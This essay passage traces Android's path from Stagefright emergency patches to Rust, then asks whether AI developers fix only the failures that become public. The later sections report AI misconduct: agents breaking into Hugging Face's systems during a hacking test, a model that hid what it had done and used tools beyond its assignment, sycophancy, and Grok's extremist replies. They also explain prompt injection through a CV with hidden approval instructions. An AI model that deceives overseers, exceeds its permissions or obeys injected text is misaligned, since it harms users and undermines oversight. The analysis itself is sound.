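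Overlap between independent searches would also help estimate how many vulnerabilities a program has. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose one team finds 100 vulnerabilities and another finds 80 in the same program. If 40 are the same, the program probably has about 100 × 80 ÷ 40 = 200. If only four are the same, it probably has about 2,000. The teams would need different tools, because two teams using the same model may find the same flaws however many others remain. The overlap that Torvalds noticed could mean that there were few flaws to find or that people used the same tools.

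Vendors could publish how many vulnerabilities turn up in new code within a year of each release, per million lines added or changed. If AI checks before release are working, that number should fall even as outside searches improve. Investigators could record how often real break-ins depended on a chain of minor bugs. If such chains are common, a vendor that has patched every critical and important bug can still have a dangerous product.

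## How did Android move from emergency patches to memory-safe code?

In 2019 Google counted 223 memory-safety bugs among the serious vulnerabilities in Android. By 2024 the yearly number was below 50. Google left most of its old C and C++ code in place and wrote more and more of its new code in safer languages. After an emergency in the summer of 2015, it had already spent several years making the old code's bugs harder to exploit.

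### Stagefright

On 27 July 2015 the phone security company Zimperium announced that its researcher Joshua Drake had found serious flaws in libstagefright, the Android library that unpacks video and audio. An attacker who knew a phone's number could send it a video by multimedia message, and in many cases the library processed the video before the owner opened the message. Virus Bulletin's *Stagefright vulnerability leaves 950 million Android devices vulnerable to remote code execution* (2015) gives the usual estimate of phones at risk, 950 million, or about 95% of all Android phones.

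Isosceles' *The Legacy of Stagefright*, a retrospective by a former member of Google's Project Zero, explains how Drake found the flaws. Drake and a colleague fed the library malformed MPEG-4 files until it crashed. The crashes themselves weren't useful to an attacker, but they showed which parts of the code were fragile. Drake then read those parts line by line.

Most of the flaws began with an integer overflow, in which a sum is too large for the space meant to store it. A 32-bit number can't exceed 4,294,967,295, and a larger sum starts again from zero. Suppose the library already holds 1,000 bytes of data, and the video file lists the next piece as 4,294,966,396 bytes long. The total, 4,294,967,396, wraps round to 100. The library sets aside 100 bytes, copies the 1,000 bytes it already holds into that space, and overwrites the next 900 bytes of memory.

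Drake had supplied a patch that checked for this. But the check mixed 32-bit and 64-bit numbers, so an attacker could get past it by declaring a length too large for 32 bits. Another security company, Exodus Intelligence, disclosed the remaining hole on 13 August.

Android also placed programs at random positions in memory, so an attacker had to guess where they were. Project Zero showed that the attacker could keep guessing, because the media service restarted five seconds after a wrong guess crashed it. A successful attack took between 30 seconds and an hour.

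### From Google to the phone

Drake had reported the flaws in April 2015, and Google accepted a fix into its own code within two days. Most phones got it much later, if at all. Phone makers used their own modified versions of Android, so each had to add the fix itself and test it on every model it still supported. Mobile carriers also influenced when their customers received an update.

Before Stagefright, Android had no separate security updates. Someone with version 4.2.1 had to wait for 4.2.2 to get security fixes, and that could take several months. In August 2015 Google started releasing patches every month, with a public bulletin listing the flaws they fixed. Samsung began its own bulletins in October and LG the following May. Google also stopped its messaging apps from processing incoming media automatically.

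According to Zimperium's *Stagefright* (2016), up to 850 million phones were still vulnerable in March 2016. This figure is a maximum, and it comes from a company that sells phone protection. Even so, two US regulators opened a joint investigation that May into how Android updates reached users.

Fixes from chip makers had to go through more steps before they reached phones. *Hey Google, What Exactly Do Your Security Patches Tell Us?* (Farhang, Kirdan and colleagues, 2019) studied 2,470 flaws from the bulletins up to January 2019. On average, a fix for Qualcomm's chip software appeared in a bulletin 308 days after Qualcomm had made it. For the Linux kernel, the core of Android, the delay was 325 days. Some phones may have received these fixes sooner because their makers took them directly from Qualcomm or Linux. But attackers could read many of the fixes in public code repositories before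 the bulletin came out, and phone makers and carriers still had to get the fixes onto phones afterward.

Monthly patches shortened the wait for fixes but did not reduce the number of bugs that needed fixing. The bulletins listed 662 flaws in 2016 and 939 in 2017, and every bulletin in the first year included flaws in media code.

### Making the old bugs less useful

Until 2015, Android's small security team responded to malicious apps, lock-screen bypasses and other problems with one-off fixes. Isosceles argues that Stagefright helped convince Android's executives that the platform depended on users' trust, much as Bill Gates had concluded at Microsoft in 2002. The executives began to invest in defences against bugs nobody had found yet.

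The first of these came with Android 7 in 2016. Until then, a single program handled most media work and had access to the camera, microphone, Bluetooth and internet. Google's *Hardening the media stack* (2016) describes how the media team split it up. They moved code that reads untrusted files into sandboxes with few or no permissions, and gave the camera and audio functions their own programs. An attacker who took over libstagefright could no longer switch on the microphone without finding a second flaw.

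Android 7 also checked for integer overflows throughout the media code. The compiler adds a test after each addition, and the program stops if the sum has wrapped around. In the example above, the program would stop when the sum came out as 100, before copying anything. The test would have worked even where the first patch failed, because it applies to the sum itself. Google found that these tests blocked most of the reported libstagefright flaws.

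These checks took a lot of work to introduce because they would crash the program on any integer overflow, even though most overflows are harmless. Engineers had to find and correct the overflows first. They also turned the checks off in some functions where they slowed the phone too much.

Vander Stoep and Zhang (2019) describe the next round, in Android 10:

- **A tighter sandbox for codecs.** Codecs are the programs that decode audio and video. Those that run in software had accounted for about 80% of the serious media flaws in 2018.
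- **Bounds checks.** The compiler added them to 11 codecs and to the Bluetooth code, at a cost of less than 1% in speed.
- **A hardened memory allocator.** The allocator is the software that hands out memory to programs. Google's new one, Scudo, holds back released memory for a while before anyone can reuse it, which makes use-after-free bugs harder to exploit, and it can detect some overflows.

Programmers could still write new memory-safety bugs. In 2018, three years after Stagefright, memory errors and integer overflows made up 90% of Android's high-severity flaws.

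Sandboxes can also have gaps. Security Arsenal's *Pixel 9 BigWave Driver* (2026) summarises an attack that Project Zero developed against one of Google's own phones. The attack starts with a flaw in a Dolby audio decoder, which runs inside the media sandbox. But the sandbox allowed access to a hardware driver called BigWave, which an attacker could use to escape the sandbox and reach the kernel.

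### Why Google left most of the old code alone

Around 2019 the Android team began to favour memory-safe languages for new code. Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) attributes this to the growing cost and complexity of dealing with memory-safety bugs. Android already used Java and Kotlin, but much of an operating system needs closer control of the hardware than they allow. Rust gives programmers that control, so it could replace C and C++ in new code.

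Rewriting all of Android's memory-unsafe code would have been an enormous job. That code makes up over 70% of the platform, according to documentation from the Android Open Source Project. Google argued that most of it could stay because bugs in unchanged code gradually run out. People find some every year, Google fixes them, and nobody adds new ones.

In Android and Chromium, the open-source base of the Chrome browser, a vulnerability lasted about 2.5 years on average before someone found it. If the chance of discovery is the same every year, the share of bugs left after *t* years is `e^(−t/2.5)`. After five years that is 13.5%, so five-year-old code has 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. Google also gives a lower figure of 3.4 times, based on research on open-source programs by Alexopoulos and colleagues (2022). That figure implies an average lifetime of about four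 years. Farhang and colleagues measured 3.7 years for Android, but they counted from the earliest line of code connected with each flaw, so their figure is an upper limit.

A small simulation with invented numbers shows what this means for the choice between new code and old. A program starts with 10 million lines of C++ and 300 memory-safety bugs. Its developers add a million lines a year, which bring 100 new bugs if they are all C++ and none if they are all Rust. Each year people find and fix a third of the bugs present at the start of the year. If the developers keep writing only C++, the total stays at 300.

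Developers could follow one of two plans. In plan A, they leave the old code alone and write a growing share of the new code in Rust. In plan B, they immediately rewrite the older half of the program in Rust but keep writing new code in C++.

| Year | Share of new code in Rust (A) | Million lines of C++ (A) | Bugs left (A) | Bugs left (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0% | 10.0 | 300 | 260 |
| 1 | 20% | 10.8 | 280 | 273 |
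| 2 | 40% | 11.4 | 247 | 282 |
| 3 | 60% | 11.8 | 204 | 288 |
| 4 | 80% | 12.0 | 156 | 292 |
| 5 | 100% | 12.0 | 104 | 295 |
| 10 | 100% | 12.0 | 14 | 299 |

Under plan A, the number of bugs falls by almost two thirds in five years, even though the program ends with 2 million more lines of C++ than it started with. Plan B results in fewer bugs than plan A only for the first year or so. The older half of the program contains only about an eighth of the bugs, because people have been finding them for years, and the new C++ soon adds as many bugs as the rewrite removed.

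Google's own simulation shows the same pattern. Google assumed that the amount of code doubles every six years and that new development takes ten years to move to memory-safe languages.

The result depends heavily on how fast people find old bugs. In OpenBSD, people found only about 14% of the remaining old bugs each year, by Ozment and Schechter's figures. At that rate, plan A would still leave 31% of the original number after ten years, instead of 5%. An average lifetime also includes only bugs that someone has found, so if a program has many bugs that nobody has looked for, its old code is less safe than the formula suggests.

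New Rust code and old C++ code have to be able to call each other to work together. Google therefore invested in tools to connect them and gave the Rust Foundation $1 million for the same purpose. A host of the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever described the approach as walling off the old code.

Google did make exceptions for code that reads untrusted data. Besides giflib, it replaced Chromium's code for reading PNG images, web fonts and JSON data. It also chose Rust for new code of this kind, such as the software that lets Pixel phones exchange files with Apple's AirDrop, according to Google's announcement of the feature.

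### What Google measured

*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reported the main results in November 2025. The table combines them with Google's figures from 2024 and the 2019 count from The Hacker News (2025).

| Measure | Result | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-safety bugs as a share of all vulnerabilities | 76% in 2019, 24% in 2024, below 20% in 2025 | Google's own code and open-source code in Android |
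| Number of memory-safety bugs | 223 in 2019, about 36 in 2024 | The 2024 figure is a projection from 27 by September |
| Memory-safety bugs per million lines | About 1,000 in C and C++, 0.2 in Rust | Past data for C and C++, and one bug in 5 million lines of Rust |
| Rollbacks | About four times fewer with Rust than with C++ | Medium and large changes by Android's own developers |
| Time in code review | About 25% less with Rust | Changes by the same developers |
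| Revisions before approval | About 20% fewer with Rust | Changes of similar size |

A rollback is the emergency removal of a change that has caused problems. It often delays other teams too, because they may have to rebuild and retest their work.

The one Rust bug was a buffer overflow in "unsafe" code in CrabbyAVIF, a library that decodes AVIF images. Google found it before any public release and gave it a number, CVE-2025-48530, to make sure the fix got priority. Scudo had placed an inaccessible region next to the memory, so the overflow would have crashed the program without giving an attacker control. Google's crash reports didn't clearly show that an overflow was the cause, which slowed the response. Scudo is the default on Pixel and many other phones, but Google does not yet require all manufacturers to use it.

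A rate based on a single bug is uncertain, but the difference is so large that this hardly matters. If five more bugs like it had gone unnoticed, Rust's rate would be 1.2 per million lines, still more than 800 times lower than the rate for C and C++. The measured rate may also be too low because much of the Rust code is young. If bugs last 2.5 years on average before someone finds them, people would have found only about a third of those in one-year-old code, so the true rate might be 0.6, three times the measured one.

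About 4% of Android's Rust code, or 200,000 lines, is in unsafe blocks. If those lines had memory-safety bugs at the same rate as C++, they would contain about 200. Vander Stoep suggests that they have far fewer partly because the compiler still applies most of its rules there, and partly because reviewers look at them more carefully.

The figures for rollbacks and reviews are weaker evidence. Google compared changes of similar size, and many of its developers work in both languages, which removes two obvious sources of bias. But C++ changes may more often involve old code that few people still understand, and changing such code would be riskier in any language.

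### How much of this was due to Rust?

Stagefright preceded the change of languages by about four years, so it can't have been the direct cause. It led to the bulletins and the hardening, and it probably made executives more willing to pay for security. Google's stated reason in 2019 was the cost of the bugs that kept appearing.

Rust can't explain the first part of the decline either. Vander Stoep's charts show very little Rust in Google's new Android code before 2023, but the share of vulnerabilities caused by memory-safety bugs had already dropped below 70% in 2022. Java and Kotlin are also memory-safe, and some of the early improvement must have come from those languages or from better protection of the old code.

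Testing is another likely cause. According to Isosceles, Google tested almost nothing in Android with malformed input in 2015, but by 2023 it tested nearly all standard media formats that way. Bugs that Google caught before release never reached a bulletin. Google accepts that such work may explain why the real decline was even steeper than in its simulation.

Google's severity ratings may also have lowered the count, which ThreatDown, a security company, says is based on critical and high-severity vulnerabilities. When Google moved the codecs into a tighter sandbox in 2019, Vander Stoep and Zhang wrote that the same bugs would now get a lower severity rating. Some bugs could therefore have dropped out of the count while they were still in the code.

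Memory-safety bugs fell from 76% of the total in 2019 to 24% in 2024, mostly because there were fewer of them. Their number dropped from 223 to 36, while the number of other bugs rose from about 70 to about 114, which also lowered the memory-safety share. If the number of other bugs had stayed at 70, the share would still have fallen to 34%.

Nearly all these figures come from Google, which has promoted Rust and has an interest in Android's reputation. Outsiders can count the flaws in the public bulletins, but they can't check how often Google rolls back code changes. The density figures are the strongest evidence for Rust, because neither a sandbox nor a change in severity ratings could explain a thousandfold difference between the languages.

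### The bulletins of 2026

The surge of AI-found bugs also reached Android. Google's September bulletin fixed 180 flaws, 32 of them critical, according to *Androidに四半期に一度の大規模セキュリティ更新* (2026), a report from the Japanese software news site 窓の杜. October's fixed 25, according to Arghire's *Android's October 2026 Updates Patch 25 Vulnerabilities* (2026), and November's fixed 216. The three bulletins listed 421 flaws in total, more than half as many as in all of 2018. Google now saves many of its fixes for a large update each quarter, so a single month's count is not very informative. AI searches found at least some of the flaws. *24 Sicherheitslücken in Android* (2026), a German news report, describes how researchers found two dozen with an AI agent from GitHub.

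The bulletins do not give each flaw's CWE type, so outsiders can't update Google's 2025 figure by counting the memory-safety bugs. Media code still has such bugs. The most prominent flaw in November was a buffer overflow in FrameDecoder.cpp, a C++ file, which could let a remote attacker run code on a phone without any action by its owner. The Hacker News' *Google Issues Patches for Critical Android Flaw That Could Allow RCE* (2026) lists Android 14 to 17 as affected, so the flaw had probably been there since at least 2023. In December Google disclosed another 85 flaws, including one that could make the MPEG-2 video decoder write outside its memory, according to The Hacker News' *Google Fixes Android Video Decoder and IMS Flaws That Could Allow RCE* (2026). Google knew of no attacks that used the December flaws.

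These discoveries test the argument for leaving old code alone. If AI finds many bugs in C++ that has not changed for ten years, that code was more dangerous than its record suggested, and rewriting it is worth more than Google assumed in 2024. If most of the bugs are in recent C++, the argument still holds. Google could settle the question by publishing the age of the code that contained each flaw.

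### Why it paid Google to prevent bugs

Google carried much of the burden of Android's memory-safety bugs. It had to investigate every report, then write and publish the patch. The same bugs also caused millions of crashes that users noticed. Because Google owned the platform, it could choose the language for new code and adapt the compiler and tools to it.

Preventing bugs was even more valuable because phone makers and carriers can delay Google's patches. However, new versions of Android also spread slowly. Zimperium found that only 13.3% of devices ran Android 6 nearly a year after its release, so many people get safer code only when they buy a new phone.

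Switching languages only for new code also kept the cost down. Google's developers were going to write that code anyway, so the extra expense was mostly for training, tools and connecting Rust to C++. The vendor in the earlier invented example, by contrast, had to spend $10 million replacing old code before it saved anything.

Vander Stoep calls Rust's effect on development speed the biggest surprise. In 2024 Google reported that it rolled back Rust changes less than half as often as C++ changes, and a year later the difference was about fourfold for larger changes. Google could not have counted on this in 2019, so it doesn't explain the original decision. But it now gives managers who care only about release dates a reason to choose Rust, and it probably helps explain why Android's developers were adding slightly more Rust than C++ by 2025, measured by lines added minus lines deleted.

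Google's influence doesn't extend to code that other companies write. Isosceles counted the libraries that unpack media files on one Samsung phone, the Galaxy S10, and found ten standard Android ones and 17 that Samsung had added, which have a reputation for getting less testing. Chip makers also write much of the software that runs on a phone. In November 2026 MediaTek disclosed critical flaws in its modem code, which it described as out-of-bounds writes. Google included the fixes in its bulletin, but MediaTek decides which programming language to use for its next modem.

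## Are AI developers under the same pressure to fix only what becomes public?

Google had to deal with much of the trouble caused by Android's memory-safety bugs, which gave it a reason to prevent them. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and other AI developers also see many of their products' failures directly, because they run most of those products themselves. But an AI model acquires its behaviour in training rather than from code written line by line, and a fault may be a tendency, such as agreeing too readily with users, that appears only in some conversations. When one of those conversations causes a scandal, the developer can correct that case or try to remove the tendency. The pressures that kept software vendors patching bugs one at a time also affect this choice, though some are weaker for AI developers and others are stronger.

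### Who pays when a chatbot does harm?

Software vendors escaped most claims because their contracts excluded liability and their customers' losses were purely financial. Those defences are much weaker in the best-known lawsuits against AI developers, which concern deaths and injuries.

A court may first have to decide whether a chatbot is a product, because the strictest rules on defects apply only to products. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. That distinction is hard to apply to a chatbot because it does its harm through words. The parties agreed to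 settle in January 2026, so no jury ruled on the design.

States have turned to consumer protection law. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states each sued OpenAI over ChatGPT. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to imitate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more. They also allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and sometimes encouraged users to harm themselves or others, and that OpenAI misled consumers about these risks. Florida had already sued in June. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that dozens of private suits have also been filed and that the states' approach has won $942 million from Meta.

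Tracing one customer's injury to one flaw was a serious obstacle in software cases, but an attorney general can usually act against misleading claims without doing so. Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026) reports that the states are asking for court-ordered safeguards as well as money. A court order to make ChatGPT less agreeable would change conversations that nobody has complained about, so it would be closer to fixing a whole class of flaws than to patching one.

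These are still allegations, and OpenAI replies that it has built parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections. It introduced a version for teenagers in August 2026, two months after Florida's suit. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that lawsuits push developers to act. Parental controls and break reminders limit a teenager's exposure to an agreeable model without making the model less agreeable.

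Lawsuits make developers bear only some of the losses their models cause. The states' complaints go beyond harm to children, as Fortune's headline *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) indicates. But an attorney general is unlikely to sue because a model invented a figure in a company's report or deleted the company's files. The company usually bears that loss itself, as it would with ordinary software.

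### What customers can see

Customers can compare models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and they hear about failures that go viral. Neither gives them much idea of how often a model fails in ordinary use.

In April 2025, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Suppose each of them had 20 conversations a week, and one conversation in 10,000 went badly wrong. Users would have a million bad conversations a week, more than enough to supply newspapers with screenshots. Yet the average user would have one only every ten years or so. Someone who tried the model for a month would probably think it reliable. Readers would learn from the screenshots that the failure was possible, but not whether a rival's model failed more often.

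Developers can also choose which results to publish. In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 took second place on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the version people could download came 32nd when the site tested it.

Published safety results are hard for a buyer to check too. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that its new model, Astra, refused 91.5% of requests in a test set designed to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The test set is OpenAI's own, so a customer can't use it to compare Astra with another company's model.

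Business customers are in a better position than buyers of Windows were. They can test several models on their own work, and may be able to switch suppliers by changing only a few lines of code. This gives developers a good reason to reduce common failures, but even a careful buyer may miss a rare one.

### Less time for testing

Competition has shortened safety tests in at least two documented cases. In May 2024 OpenAI launched GPT-4o a day before Google's annual developer conference. Employees told The Washington Post, in *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe* (2024), that the company had compressed the main safety tests into one week. The Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) reported that staff and outside testers now had days to examine new models, down from months. Testers had about six months with GPT-4, and one said that they found some of its dangerous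 abilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. That could well save time on known problems, but it helps less with problems nobody has written a test for.

In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) calls this possibly the first public example of a leading developer slowing work on a model because of concerns about hacking. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks and held back certain larger training runs for longer, restarting one of them on 28 August.

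The pause followed an embarrassing failure in which OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. Astra was not involved. OpenAI used the pause to isolate its training systems, monitor them more closely and strengthen the training meant to keep models within their instructions. These measures addressed much more than the one break-in, much as Microsoft's review of Windows covered more than the bugs that the worms had used. In both cases, though, the company slowed down after outsiders had already been harmed.

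### What do the new laws count?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for the largest developers of advanced models. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the main duties:

| Law | Takes effect | Main duty besides publishing a safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
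| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Undergo an independent audit every year from 2028 |

California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers cases where someone steals or tampers with a model, or a developer loses control of one, and a person is hurt or killed as a result. It also covers cases where a catastrophic risk materializes, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happened outside a test designed to provoke it.

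Most of the failures that have embarrassed AI developers would not meet the definition. For example, it excludes a chatbot that flatters or insults hundreds of millions of people. The public CVE list has the opposite weakness, since it includes many trivial software flaws.

The rule on deception covers failures that the public never sees. But a developer can report only what it notices, so one that monitors its models closely may have more to report than one that hardly monitors them. Software companies that searched their own code for bugs had the same problem with their security metrics. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on detecting, investigating and externally reporting critical safety incidents, so reporting laws may at least make developers assign people to this work.

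An audit could do more to prevent problems, because an auditor can examine tests and safeguards before anything goes wrong. But if the auditor checks only whether a developer followed its own published framework, the developer can pass by promising little in it.

### A CVE system for AI flaws

Outside researchers who find a flaw in a model often have nowhere suitable to report it. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a system borrowed from software security. Researchers would file standard reports that describe the flaw, the versions it affects and how to reproduce it. Developers would run disclosure programmes that accept a wide range of flaws, and would promise not to sue good-faith researchers or close their accounts. A coordination centre would pass each report to every company it might concern.

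The centre would be especially useful for dealing with jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request so that a model ignores its safety training. One jailbreak may work on several companies' models.

The proposed reports would also estimate how often a flaw occurs, which severity scores for software bugs don't include. Frequency matters for AI because a model that gives dangerous medical advice once in ten conversations needs different treatment from one that does so once in a million, even if their worst answers are equally bad.

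Deciding what counts as one flaw would be harder in an AI model than in ordinary software. The organisations that assign CVE numbers now consider whether a vendor could fix each bug independently. But a user can word the same harmful request in thousands of ways, and a developer may be able to block one wording with a filter, or retrain the model to comply less often with all of them. If a public list gave each wording its own entry, developers would have an incentive to filter individual wordings rather than retrain the model.

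Some developers pay for reports of jailbreaks. In 2025 Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, one method that gets past a model's defences on many questions about dangerous weapons. OpenAI offered the same amount for a single prompt that made GPT-5 answer all ten of its test questions about biological and chemical dangers. These bounties come closer to paying for a whole class of failures than a software bounty does, because a method that works on only one question earns little or nothing. But they cover only a few extreme dangers, so researchers who found that a model flattered unhappy users would not have qualified.

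OpenAI also says it is working with other companies on a common scale for rating jailbreaks. A shared scale would help developers decide which reports to handle first, as CVSS scores do for software. It could also have the same drawback as CVSS, since a developer can fix every highly rated jailbreak without asking why its defences keep failing.

### The update that flattered users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the second of OpenAI's two accounts, explains in unusual detail how this happened.

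OpenAI had adjusted the model by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

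A small example with invented scores shows how that can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' thumbs give them 0.5 and 0.9:

| Weight of users' thumbs | Honest answer | Flattering answer | Which answer training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.50 | Honest |
| 30% | 0.71 | 0.62 | Honest |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.70 | Flattering |

What the model learns reverses at a weight of about 43%, so a small change near that point can reverse it without anyone intending to.

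Before the launch, OpenAI's automatic tests of the model's behaviour looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of the tests used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

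The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. Late that night OpenAI edited the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before every conversation. The next day it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The edit and the rollback resemble a patch because they removed this failure but did not prevent a later update from causing another.

In its first account, OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback. It promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, to change its training and system prompts to discourage flattery, and to let more people test models before release. The programmer Simon Willison found this explanation "relatively thin" but compared the second account to a good engineering report on a service failure (Willison, 2025).

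The second account announced changes to the process:

- OpenAI would add tests for sycophancy to those it runs before a launch.
- Problems of behaviour, including deception and unreliability, could block a launch even if users' ratings were good.
- Testers' judgement would count for more, and some updates would go first to volunteers.
- OpenAI would announce even small updates and list their known limitations.

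These changes go beyond the failure that people complained about. A sycophancy test can catch the tendency in every later update, much as Microsoft's security teams added tools after finding a pattern of flaws. Letting testers' concerns block a launch could also catch problems that have no test yet. But OpenAI made all these promises only after a public failure, and outsiders can't easily check how well it kept them. Some customers also wanted the agreeable model. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, so many people complained that OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back for paying users.

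### Grok's instructions

xAI's chatbot, Grok, answers questions in public on the social network X, so its failures spread quickly. In early July 2025 xAI added a line to Grok's system prompt telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. Two days later, on 8 July, Grok praised Hitler in replies to users and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted many of the posts, and it deleted the new line the same day.

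On 12 July xAI apologised and gave a fuller explanation. An update to the code that supplies Grok's instructions had been active for 16 hours. The instructions included matching the tone of the posts Grok was answering, even extremist ones, and not being afraid to offend people. xAI said the underlying model was not the cause, and that it had removed the code and reorganised the surrounding system.

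If xAI was right about the cause, removing the instructions was sensible. But it had released a new model, Grok 4, on 9 July, and within a week it had to edit the instructions again. When asked for its surname, Grok 4 searched the web, found jokes about the previous week's posts, and answered "Hitler". When asked for its opinion on a controversial subject, it sometimes looked up what xAI's owner, Elon Musk, thought. xAI instructed it to rely on its own analysis instead. These edits dealt with the answers people had noticed, and were more like patching than anything OpenAI did after its April update.

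xAI did make the repairs easier to follow. After an earlier scandal in May, when an employee had changed Grok's instructions without permission, the company started publishing them. Outsiders could therefore see the line appear and disappear in July. xAI had also promised in May to review changes more carefully and to monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and neither measure prevented the July failure.

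### A model that OpenAI didn't release

OpenAI decided to hold back a model before the public had seen anything go wrong. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

GPT-6.1 Astra had failed in two ways. It was more deceptive, trying to hide what it had or hadn't done during a task, and it used outside tools and services beyond its assignment without asking permission. In *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, Gangwar (2026) adds that OpenAI had expected the model to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, released earlier that month, especially in working without human help.

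In April 2025, good ratings from users outweighed testers' doubts at OpenAI. The company then promised that deception could block a launch, and in September 2026 it blocked the launch of a model for that reason. No customer had used the model, and OpenAI gave up a product it could have sold. This is good evidence against the idea that AI developers act only on public failures.

The decision still came after other models had failed publicly. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built tests from the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of the tests when OpenAI switched off its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. On 1 September OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date, meaning the one most likely to act as its developers intended. Less than a month later,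 it judged that model's successor too deceptive to release. A good result on tests inspired by the last incident evidently doesn't carry over to the next model.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait. A model that lies about its work would soon have cost paying customers money, and OpenAI was already facing lawsuits. The delay was also short. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026). This doesn't make the decision less sensible, but it means OpenAI may have less reason to hold back a model when its faults are harder for customers to notice, or when there is no recent model to sell in the meantime.

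*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) gives OpenAI credit for stopping GPT-6.1 Astra but objects that a private company should not be the one to make that decision. The objection is strongest for cases nobody hears about. Outsiders know that OpenAI stopped this model, but they can't tell how many others only just passed, or whether a competitor would have released it.

### Changing a model for everyone at once

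AI developers can correct a failure much faster than most software vendors. OpenAI controls the computers that run ChatGPT, so it restored the older GPT-4o within about a day of deciding to, and users didn't have to install anything. In 2015, the fix for the Stagefright bugs in Android reached most phones months late, if at all.

Correcting failures quickly spares users a lot of harm, but it also makes early release more attractive, as cheap patches did for software vendors. A company that can change its product for 500 million people overnight has an even stronger reason to release first and fix problems later, unless a failure does damage before anyone notices. A later rollback doesn't help a user who has already stopped taking medicine on a chatbot's advice.

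A developer's central fix doesn't always reach every user. Once people have downloaded a model such as Llama, its developer can't change their copies. Developers also often keep older versions available, with their old faults, because businesses dislike it when a model they have built on suddenly behaves differently.

AI developers also see far more of how their products behave in use. A company that sold word processors on disks learned of a flaw when somebody reported it. OpenAI noticed the problem with GPT-4o within two days by watching early use and feedback. It also runs automatic monitors that check Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop a task that seems to exceed the user's permission.

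This should help developers find failures before journalists do. Developers will also find it harder to plead ignorance in court if they had records of a danger and did nothing. But they still have to look for the right thing. OpenAI had plenty of data about the new GPT-4o before its launch, and it showed that users liked the model.

### When nobody knows a general fix

SQL injection persisted for years although parameterised queries prevent it. Prompt injection, a similar-looking attack on AI models, has no equivalent fix. The attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. For example, if a recruiter uses a model to score job applications, a candidate might add invisible text to their CV instructing the model to approve the application.

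In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against treating prompt injection like SQL injection. Its technical director David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a database handles commands and data in different ways, so a programmer can keep them apart. A language model receives both as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can mark some of the text as data, train the model to give it less authority, or scan it for suspicious phrases. These measures lower the risk, but the model has no firm boundary between commands and data, and an attacker can reword a blocked phrase in endless ways. The NCSC therefore thinks developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

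It recommends limiting the damage instead. A model that reads emails from strangers should have no more power than those strangers have, so it should not be able to send files or make payments. Ordinary software should enforce that limit, because an attacker can't persuade it to make an exception.

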